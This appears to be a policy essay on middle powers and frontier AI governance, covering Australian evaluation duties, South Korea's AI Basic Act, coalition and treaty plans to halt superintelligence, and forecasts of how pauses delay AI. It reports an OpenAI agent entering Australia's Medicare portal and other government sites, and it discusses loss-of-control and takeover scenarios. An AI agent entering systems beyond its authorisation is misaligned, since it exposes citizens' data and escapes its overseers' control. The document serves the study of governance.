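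Developers have been friendly so far, though on a narrow point. OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026). That was five weeks before Albanese announced the full plan, and reporting a breach is much less of a burden for a developer than admitting outside evaluators. Both companies also had good reason to be agreeable, because they were waiting for clearance for large data centres, planned by other firms, where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power.

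### What other countries have put into law

Australia will be unusual if it passes the evaluation duty. Schwab and colleagues recorded what twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, had adopted or proposed as of 30 July 2026. None of the twenty has a frontier developer. They read the original legal and policy texts and divided them into individual provisions, so that a long strategy with one relevant sentence would not count as much as a detailed law. Local experts helped check the results.

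The survey covers four areas of governance, which follow a model from before its release to the aftermath of an accident:

1. assessing systemic risk;
2. evaluating models and verifying what developers claim about them;
3. prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and monitoring for breaches;
4. reporting serious incidents.

The researchers recorded an absence as a finding when they could confirm that a jurisdiction had nothing in one of these areas. This is a strength of the design, because a country with many strategies and no duties can look like a leader in most AI policy inventories, which list the documents each country has.

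Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas, and eleven have them in all four. But only five have more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Many countries have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

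The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because the survey includes guidance, national strategies and draft laws, so a government can lower its binding share by publishing another guideline without changing its laws. The figure also gives a vague legal sentence the same weight as a strict one. The absence of an evaluation duty is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how many other documents a country has produced.

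The survey by Schwab and colleagues is evidence about what governments have chosen to do. It cannot show what would happen if one of them imposed the duty, because outside the EU no developer in the survey's scope has yet been under such a duty. Schwab and colleagues describe the sceptical case, which they take from Leicht, as "not yet answerable from the published record". Their survey adds to that record, but settling the matter would require evidence of how developers behave under a binding rule.

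A lack of will is also hard to distinguish from a lack of power. A government that expects to lose a fight with a developer or with Washington may never draft the law, and its weakness will look like a lack of interest. Leicht and his opponents would both expect few binding duties, for different reasons.

Australia is better evidence about the role of political will, because it changed its position within about a year, when its population and wealth cannot have changed much. It dropped the guardrails in 2025 and announced the duties in November 2026, after an American company's agent had entered government websites and the public had found out. But by then developers also wanted Australian data centres, so the government may have had more bargaining power as well as more resolve.

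Some less wealthy countries also want to regulate AI. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. If these drafts become law, they will test whether these countries have enough market power to make developers comply. That will be a harder test than Australia, where developers already plan to invest heavily.

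### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, another middle power, already has a binding law that covers foreign developers. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

Most of the Act concerns deployment. Companies must tell people in advance when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, must also manage its risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

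Developers of the most powerful systems, those that meet the Act's computing threshold and its two other tests, have a separate duty. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This duty covers development, so it goes further than most countries have gone. But developers assess the risks themselves. Schwab and colleagues find that no country outside the EU has a binding evaluation duty for developers. They treat risk assessment and evaluation as separate areas, which would explain why this law doesn't contradict their finding.

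The Act also requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, so that someone in the country can answer for the company. One of the size thresholds is an average of a million daily users in Korea. A country of five million people could copy the rule, but it would need a much lower threshold.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it, but the maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. No frontier developer would change a training run to avoid a fine that small. If large developers comply, they will do so to stay on good terms with the government of a country where they sell their products, or because compliance costs them little.

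South Korea has shown that a middle power can write a binding law that extends to AI development abroad. It is still uncertain whether a middle power can make an unwilling developer obey, and the law's early record will provide little evidence while the grace period lasts.

### New Zealand's choice

New Zealand has so far chosen a lighter approach. Its July 2025 AI strategy encouraged businesses to adopt AI and relied on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and human rights, instead of a separate AI act.

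*Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), a question-and-answer article from New Zealand's Science Media Centre, includes comments from Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington. He proposed a national AI institute, like Australia's, to oversee and govern the use of AI in New Zealand so that the benefits went to New Zealanders ahead of the large technology companies. He accepted that the country "can't directly control what happens overseas", but thought better governance at home would give it a part in international discussions.

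Lensen said New Zealanders are among the world's heaviest users of AI such as Anthropic's Claude, according to the companies' own figures, and also among the most distrustful of it, according to repeated surveys. He regards the distrust as healthy. He said that because New Zealand cannot compete to build large models, it should aim to be a critical and responsible adopter. Singapore is taking a similar approach, though its government puts more emphasis on speed.

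The proposal does not specify what the institute could compel anyone to do. Most other countries' institutes only test and advise, although "oversee and govern" suggests a regulator. An institute without legal powers could still be useful to a small state. A hospital board in Dunedin is unlikely to employ anyone who can critically read a developer's safety report, but a national team could review the report once on behalf of all hospitals.

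Its budget would limit what the institute could do by itself. When Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2024, Britain had set aside €116 million for its AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, and the EU €46.5 million for its AI Office. New Zealand could not easily match either, but its institute could use tests and tools built by others. Hacker and colleagues recommend public testing tools such as AI Verify, an open-source toolkit from Singapore, another small state.

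### Which duties depend on the developer

A law is symbolic if it orders a company in San Francisco to do something that a government in Canberra or Wellington can neither observe nor enforce. Only some of the duties in these plans are open to that objection.

A government can regulate its own agencies and domestic businesses without the developer's help. It can refuse to buy a model, require banks to have a person review refused loans, or punish fraudsters. It can also protect its own systems better. After the Medicare breach, the Australian committee recommended an immediate review of the protections on all government data repositories, a step that does not depend on OpenAI. Officials can also do some testing without the developer's permission, since anyone can buy access to a publicly sold model.

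Incident reporting is harder, because the developer usually knows first. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal and three other Australian government websites, and the government heard about it three months later. Better monitoring might have caught the intrusions sooner, but no government can monitor what happens inside a foreign company's laboratory.

Even so, a reporting law can change what a willing company does. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that when the company learned of the breaches it was still trying to "come up with a standard to apply". A law would have supplied the standard and a deadline. An unwilling company could still stay silent, but an employee or another government might reveal the incident later, and the company would then have to answer for the concealment as well.

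Evaluation before release depends almost completely on the developer. Outsiders cannot test a model that is not yet on sale, or a version without its safeguards, unless the company gives them access. They also cannot tell whether the company protects the model's weights properly. The Australian committee's most ambitious idea was to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents. That could work only if the companies let the experts in and answered them honestly.

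Britain's experience shows that expertise does not remove this dependence. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, and Britain's AISI is one of the best-known government testing bodies in the world, but it relies on developers' agreement to test unreleased models. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that British law lacks statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity.

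Statutory powers would help Britain more than Australia, because British officials could visit an office where people develop frontier models. Australia would have to rely on fining companies that have Australian customers or assets, barring them from selling, or refusing them permits. These penalties are serious for OpenAI and Anthropic while they wait for their data centres, but they would matter little to a company that earned almost nothing in the country.

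A government in a weaker position can place the duty on the buyer instead. New Zealand could forbid its hospitals to use any model that an independent body has not tested, and could accept test results from Britain or the EU. This would also work for open-weight models used in hospitals, since the rule binds the hospital and not the developer. Hacker and colleagues' reasoning about local enforcement would apply, because every organisation with a duty would be in New Zealand.

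If developers ignored such a rule, hospitals would have to do without the best models, and patients might be worse off. The rule would also do nothing about people who have no reason to obey it, such as a criminal with a downloaded model, or about an agent that escapes its developer's control abroad.

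## The case for joint restraint by many smaller countries

A law that binds only New Zealand's hospitals cannot stop a company in California from training a more capable model. Some campaigners accept this and conclude that smaller countries should combine their leverage. The most detailed plan comes from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, though Leicht thinks it would be impossible to win support for it. The organisations want a coalition strong enough to make the United States and China stop trying to build superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition that only wanted safety tests before release would need much less power.

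### The Vassal's Wager

The plan builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier forecast by the same group. The forecast focuses on a future in which AI automates the main steps of AI research. The country with the strongest AI would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead would grow until it could overpower every other country.

The group expects such a race to end in one of three ways. One superpower could win and dominate the world permanently. Humans could lose control of the AI, which might cause their extinction. Or a losing superpower could attack the leader's AI programme while it still had the chance, starting a major war.

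Countries outside the race to develop frontier AI would have no say in the result but would have to live with it, and they have little prospect of catching up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts private AI investment in the United States at almost $286 billion in 2025 and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending.

A single middle power could not stop the race alone either. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding the inputs needed to make AI chips, but the group expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define which research would provoke an attack, and it could not carry out the threat in stages.

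The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the group calls the Vassal's Wager. For this to work, the ally must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rivals, and then respect the sovereignty of a partner that can no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met, the strategy would succeed about 41% of the time. The 80% figure is invented to illustrate how a country could trust its ally on every point and still dislike the bet.

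Countries that join an alliance can still bargain over its terms. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to exploit the fact that the United States needs their help to beat China. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says the United Arab Emirates has bargained well and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The country gave up the aim of full technological independence and used its capital and energy to get advanced American models and a place in the American data centre network.

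Such a bargain protects the weaker side as long as the stronger side needs something from it. In the forecast, that need ends when the stronger ally has superintelligence. If AI progress levels off earlier, the Emirati bargain may hold for decades, and the group says it cannot forecast that case in detail. The premise therefore depends on the prediction that automated research will lead to overwhelming power. Small states have reason to worry even if they think this unlikely, because few of them have as much to offer Washington as the Emirates do.

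### How the agreement would work

Conjecture and ControlAI designed their agreement to pressure countries that refuse to join a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence. They do not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first.

Under the mildest measures, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. Conjecture and ControlAI compare this to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The comparison understates how much members would give up, because most countries depend on American or Chinese companies for their best AI, whereas few depended on outsiders for chemical weapons. Until a superpower joined, members could lose access to much of the technology that Leicht wants them to adopt.

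Members would increase the penalties if a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, starting with tighter export controls and moving to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would agree in advance on the penalty for each red line and impose it together. The target would then know what to expect, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. For example, if the United States allowed a company to automate its research without inspection, and this crossed the second red line, Canada would not have to decide alone whether to provoke its neighbour.

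In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence by declaring the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. In their view, this would permit them to use force against it.

The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. A country would therefore give up little by signing early, and each signature would show other governments that they might not have to act alone. Conjecture and ControlAI chose a threshold high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one.

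They expect the coalition to grow after that, because each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining. The other would then face isolation from the rest of the world, which would give it a strong reason to join too.

### Which countries the coalition would need

Wealth and population are distributed very differently across countries, so a coalition needs different members to meet each half of the threshold. The European Union and five rich middle powers would easily meet the GDP half but not the population half. The shares below are approximate figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

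| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Australia | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| **Subtotal** | **30.2%** | **9.2%** |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| **Total** | **33.7%** | **27.0%** |

Without India, the six would need to recruit countries with about another 11% of the world's people to reach 20%. Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico together would bring them almost exactly to that level, so they would need all four and probably one more. With India, the European Union would need no other partner, because the two have about 21.5% of world GDP and 23% of world population. Measuring GDP by purchasing power would lower Europe's share and raise India's, but the conclusions would be the same.

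The European Union is nearly as hard to replace. Without it, a coalition of India, the five rich middle powers, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia would have 20.4% of world GDP. That is just above the 20% threshold, so the coalition would fall short if any of the nine refused to join.

China could also supply the population the agreement needs, but its membership would make the agreement look like a Chinese campaign against the United States. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, warns that Washington would not accept arrangements that help China-aligned countries undermine American interests.

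The threshold also leaves out control over the supply of advanced chips, which is the most useful form of leverage. Taiwan has less than 1% of the world's GDP, yet the coalition could hardly restrict that supply without it. Taiwan relies on American arms to deter China, so it may be the hardest member to recruit.

India may not be much easier. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, finds that all three gain influence by delaying, hedging and aligning with different powers on different issues. Joining an agreement with fixed penalties would mean giving up that flexibility. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, treats India and Brazil as swing states and says any such coalition should try to appeal to them. It also points to existing groups, including the CPTPP, a Pacific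 trade agreement. The CPTPP's 12 members, which include New Zealand and Singapore, together have only about 14% of world GDP and 7% of world population.

Small states would add almost nothing to the coalition's totals. Singapore has about 0.5% of world GDP, New Zealand 0.2% and Estonia 0.04%. Estonia would still matter because EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states. It could block sanctions by the EU, which supplies more than half of the coalition's economic weight.

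Small states can also help start a coalition. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Together, the two have about 0.7% of world GDP. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) counted 21 countries, including the Netherlands, and noted that the United States and China were missing. President Trump rejected international governance of AI the day after the declaration.

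Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrollable AI, wanted governments to go further and close their markets to companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Signing a declaration is far easier than doing that, and easier still than imposing an embargo on the United States, so the signatures are weak evidence that the same governments would join the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement.

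### Starting with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China rather than by smaller countries. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. Other countries would join later, and those with significant power or particular leverage over AI might get a seat on the council.

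The agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 operations, one-tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe. Because better algorithms could produce stronger models with the same computation, the coalition would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer.

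To verify compliance, governments would find the existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This would affect universities in small states as well as American laboratories. Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades.

They start with the two superpowers because the developers are there. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Enforcement would be easier than in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, because the superpowers would mostly be pressuring weaker countries that depend on them for trade and technology.

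MIRI acknowledges that smaller countries may hesitate to join, because monitoring would cost them more relative to the size of their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. It proposes that the founding members pay for much of the early work and offer later members technical help and access to shared computing clusters. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters, and could still face sanctions or sabotage if it then tried to build superintelligence.

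If joint restraint worked, New Zealand would be safer from catastrophe but would have little more influence than before, since it would probably never sit on the Executive Council. But it would no longer have to bet on which superpower would win the AI race.

The two plans can also fit together. Conjecture and ControlAI wanted their coalition to push countries to join a verification system, and suggested that the relevant articles of MIRI's draft could provide one. The draft sets out what the superpowers would do once they agreed, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The coalition is an attempt to create that political will from outside.

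ControlAI has since put more emphasis on Washington. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, its founder, Miotti (2026), argues that the United States should first ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international ban. Miotti was writing for an American magazine, so the change may partly reflect the audience. But this request is easier to make of an ally than the one in the coalition plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another plan from July that also depends on the two superpowers, which would agree to a "verified slowdown".

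### Keeping the members together

Leicht's main objection to the coalition is that every middle power in it would gain a great deal by defecting. If Australia left, the coalition would lose less than 2% of world GDP and remain almost as strong, while Australia would regain normal trade with the United States and access to American models. Canada or South Korea could reason the same way, so the coalition could collapse even if all its members wanted it to succeed.

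Washington could try to make this happen by offering one member an exemption from retaliation and threatening another with the loss of military support. *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it*, published by the Australian commentary site The Strategist, quotes Elbridge Colby, an American under secretary of defense, describing access to the American arms industry as "a privilege, not a right". India would be an obvious target, because its departure would leave the seven-member coalition in the table with only 9% of the world's population.

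Conjecture and ControlAI meant the joint penalties to spread retaliation among the members, but a superpower could still single one out. A co-author of the proposal conceded this when a reader raised it, and said the first version had not dealt with it. He or she suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold an existing coalition together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join. The remaining members would also have to impose them on a friendly country while facing the same pressure from the superpower.

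The author's other answer is more persuasive. A government would be hard to bribe if it believed that even the best outcome of the race would leave the United States in complete control of its country. The author accepts that weaker motives, such as commercial advantage or irritation with Washington, could easily be abandoned. So the plan depends on leaders in many countries being deeply convinced of the danger, and remaining so after elections.

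Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, doubts that middle powers have enough in common to act together, arguing from history that they lack the "ideological glue" for a lasting and powerful movement. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) discusses the superpowers, but its examples of rivals who joined forces against a greater danger can serve as a reply to such doubts. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

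These examples show that allies do not need a common ideology. But in each case the enemy was visible and had already attacked somebody. MIRI admits that the danger from superintelligence is less clear and does not come from a hostile state. A coalition of middle powers would also differ because it would be acting against a country that many of its members rely on for protection.

That reliance also makes the threats harder to believe. A threat works only if the target expects members to carry it out even though doing so would hurt them. A European government that needs American weapons would have trouble convincing Washington that it would support an embargo, let alone the sabotage of digital infrastructure that Leicht interprets the plan as including. Agreeing on penalties beforehand would help governments coordinate and would embarrass any that backed out, but it could not force a parliament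 to approve an embargo. Leicht adds that the plan gives members no safe way to back down, and that Americans would be offended by foreigners regulating the American economy without the consent of American voters.

Threats of milder penalties are more credible because members could refuse to buy an AI service, or tighten controls on a few exports, without damaging their whole economies. A coalition might therefore have more success backing modest demands with such penalties than demanding a complete halt.

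### The claim of self-defence

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers also accept a right to act against an attack that is about to happen, though they disagree about how close it must be. Training a model is neither an armed attack nor a clear sign of one, but Conjecture and ControlAI would have member countries treat the most dangerous research as equivalent.

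Countries cannot create such a right against the United States by agreeing on it among themselves, because a treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it. Precedent is also against them. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Attacking a reactor that might eventually produce a bomb is in some ways easier to justify as self-defence than attacking a data centre because it might eventually produce superintelligence.

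Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that their measures depart significantly from established custom. They argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas the first country to automate AI research might gain an irreversible lead. Countries that waited for an actual attack would then be unable to defend themselves. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the law already permits force.

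*Article XII* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly invokes Article 51 and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Enforcing such a treaty against its own members would be on firmer legal ground, because they would have accepted its enforcement terms when they joined. Enforcement against a country that never joined would face the same difficulty as the middle-power plan.

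The practical obstacle is even greater, because most middle powers lack the means to attack a rival or to deter retaliation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that countries would use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence. That forecast is about great powers, which have the means to do both. The group behind the coalition plan had itself described nuclear deterrence by middle powers as "exceedingly shaky". Miotti's June essay mentioned export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deter countries outside a treaty, but not military force.

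### Sanctions against a country that expects to win

Economic pressure works by making a policy's losses outweigh its gains. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was a few years away and would give them permanent dominance, they might accept almost any temporary loss to get it. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that even complete economic isolation might fail at that point, and that members might need more extreme measures.

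When a reader raised this problem, the same author replied that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. This is plausible for countries that supply essential equipment, if the superpowers need several years to replace it. But the final step would then depend on the military threat, which is the weakest part of the plan.

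Acting early is safer, because sanctions can still change a superpower's calculations, but that is also when the danger is hardest to demonstrate. A government in Delhi or Brussels might want to see AI automate most of AI research before it agreed to give up American models and risk an embargo. Washington and Beijing would take the same evidence as a sign that the race was nearly won. The plan therefore works only if many middle powers are convinced of the danger well before the superpowers are convinced of how much they could gain.

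## Whether one country's restraint changes the worldwide pace

Campaigners want a coalition largely because of the objection that if one country stops, others will carry on. The strength of this objection depends on displacement, the share of the activity that moves abroad. For most bans, displacement would be partial, because a company that loses one data centre can usually rent another, but perhaps later or at a higher price.

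### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a small state has 1% of the world's AI computing capacity and shuts it all down, and 80% of the activity moves abroad. The worldwide loss is then 0.2%. If world capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, growth makes up that loss in about 19 hours.

For a country with a share *c* of world capacity, displacement *d* and a yearly growth factor *g*, the formula is:

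delay in years = −ln(1 − *c*(1 − *d*)) / ln *g*

The delay does not build up over time. World capacity keeps growing at the same rate as before, 19 hours behind schedule.

In a far more extreme case, all the capacity outside the United States and China would vanish and none of the activity would move elsewhere. The delay would be about 51 days if that capacity is 12% of the total, the older estimate, or 79 days if it is 18%, Epoch AI's newer figure.

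The growth rate is uncertain, because Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold growth refers to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, and total installed capacity may grow at a different rate. But the results change only modestly if capacity doubles each year instead, with the 19 hours becoming 25 and the 51 days becoming 67. Displacement matters more, since the small state would cause a delay of four days if none of its activity moved elsewhere. That is still very little, and 1% is a generous share for a small state, since all the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union have about 7% between them.

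### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats all computing as interchangeable and assumes that a country affects nothing beyond its own data centres. Neither is quite true.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that others cannot quickly replace. Taiwan has leverage because it makes the chips, while New Zealand has nothing comparable to withhold. Taiwan's share of computing capacity is a poor guide to that leverage, because losing a chip factory reduces growth everywhere, whereas losing a data centre removes some existing capacity. Suppose a chip shortage cut one year's growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold. Capacity would end the year 40% lower than expected, and making up the difference at the old rate would take almost seven months.

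A national ban on frontier research could slightly speed up frontier development worldwide. Some of the country's researchers would probably move to San Francisco, where they would have more chips and more expert colleagues, and they might contribute more to the frontier there than they had at home.

A government can also influence others by example, as Finland and Norway did in leading the September declaration on human control of AI. But closing a data centre costs much more than signing a declaration, so fewer countries would probably copy it.

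Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (use to train their own) and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, the claim that "others will carry on" is partly wrong even about America's main rival. But a country without a frontier developer has no leading model for anyone to copy, so its restraint would not slow others in this way.

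A law can apply to work done abroad, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does, so the share of computing capacity inside South Korea is a poor measure of what that law could achieve.

### What a six-week delay at a leading developer achieves

Anthropic's recent delay of one of its own training runs is a useful comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out voluntary steps by the company and proposals for legislation. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few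 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Lifland was considering how much later dangerous AI would arrive, whereas Amodei was considering one company's lead over its rivals. Six weeks is a large part of that lead, but losing it would not necessarily delay dangerous AI by six weeks.

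Lifland's figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version. The forecasters take the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and extend it until AI can do all of a developer's coding. They then estimate how long AI would need to match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, and how quickly it would improve itself after that. They run many simulations with different assumptions to produce a range of dates.

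In most of these simulations, better software contributes more to progress than more computing power does, which probably explains why the estimated delay is so short. Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research, so its staff and their AI tools could keep finding better methods and use them when the run began. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) similarly argues that, under limits on pretraining in general, companies would accumulate unused improvements and could catch up quickly once the limits ended. They could also keep improving existing models through post-training, the later stages that build on pretraining.

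The group estimates that continuous limits on research have larger effects. Lifland examined waiting periods, which bar a company from using a new model for AI research until some time after finishing it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
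|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement by AI |

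The effect also depends on the milestone. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study superintelligence, which comes later than automated research. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because during the wait researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

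None of these figures is precise. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and builds an alternative with eight. The forecasters describe many of their settings as "intuitive guesses". Their dates have also moved a great deal. In December 2025, Lifland's median forecast for full automation of coding was mid-2032. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the whole team expected full automation of AI research, a later milestone, in 2027.

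Estimates of a delay are probably more reliable than the forecast dates, because an error in the model affects the forecasts both with and without the delay. But if large training runs matter more than the group assumes, Anthropic's decision could postpone dangerous capabilities by weeks.

Lifland's estimate suggests that a small state would gain little time even if it managed to influence a developer. If Singapore persuaded Anthropic to postpone a training run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. A cap on research computing would achieve more, but enforcing it would require auditors who could see how a developer uses its chips, and Singapore cannot send auditors into a laboratory in California.

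Amodei said Anthropic wanted the delay to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Slowing the frontier was not the main purpose. If six more weeks of work make the weights harder to steal, other countries benefit even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. A small state therefore has more reason to seek such improvements than delay for its own sake.

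Lifland doubts that even the United States could slow AI enough by itself. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. On this view, the worldwide pace depends on whether both countries agree to slow down.

### Whether stopping could serve a great power's own interest

People who consider such an agreement hopeless often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

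*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to build superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side should prefer that neither builds it and should race only if it expects the other to. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence could overpower any military. But if it could, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it, and a rival that expected to lose the race might attack first. An agreement not to build it is possible if each side can verify that the other is complying.

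*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the disagreement mathematically. Two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower, but its AI is safe if it wins.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1 and as much as the winner if *W* is 0. If either state causes a loss of control, both lose *C*. *C* can be greater than 1 because the harm from extinction could be much greater than the benefit of victory. The probability of winning also depends on how far ahead the Frontrunner is and on σ, which represents how much luck affects the result.

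With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, two evenly matched states that both race each have a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning falls to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to about 12%, because the state that is still racing will probably win. By the paper's formulas, pausing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is at least 8.9, meaning that a catastrophe is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

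If the other state has also paused, the calculation changes. A state that broke ranks and raced would probably win, but it would create a risk of catastrophe that did not exist before. Continuing to pause is then the better choice once *C* reaches 1.6. The thresholds fall if winning matters less or if the winner is harder to predict:

| Evenly matched states | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
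|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 (Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption). If *C* is above 8.9, both pause without needing any assurance (Safe Harmony). In between, each state will pause only if it expects the other to (Trust).

The fourth possibility, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. If the Frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 on the paper's scale and *C* is 2, it does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. The Laggard does best by racing, because the Frontrunner's pause gives it a chance to catch up. The model therefore supports part of the usual objection, since a leader that pauses cannot assume that the country behind it will pause too.

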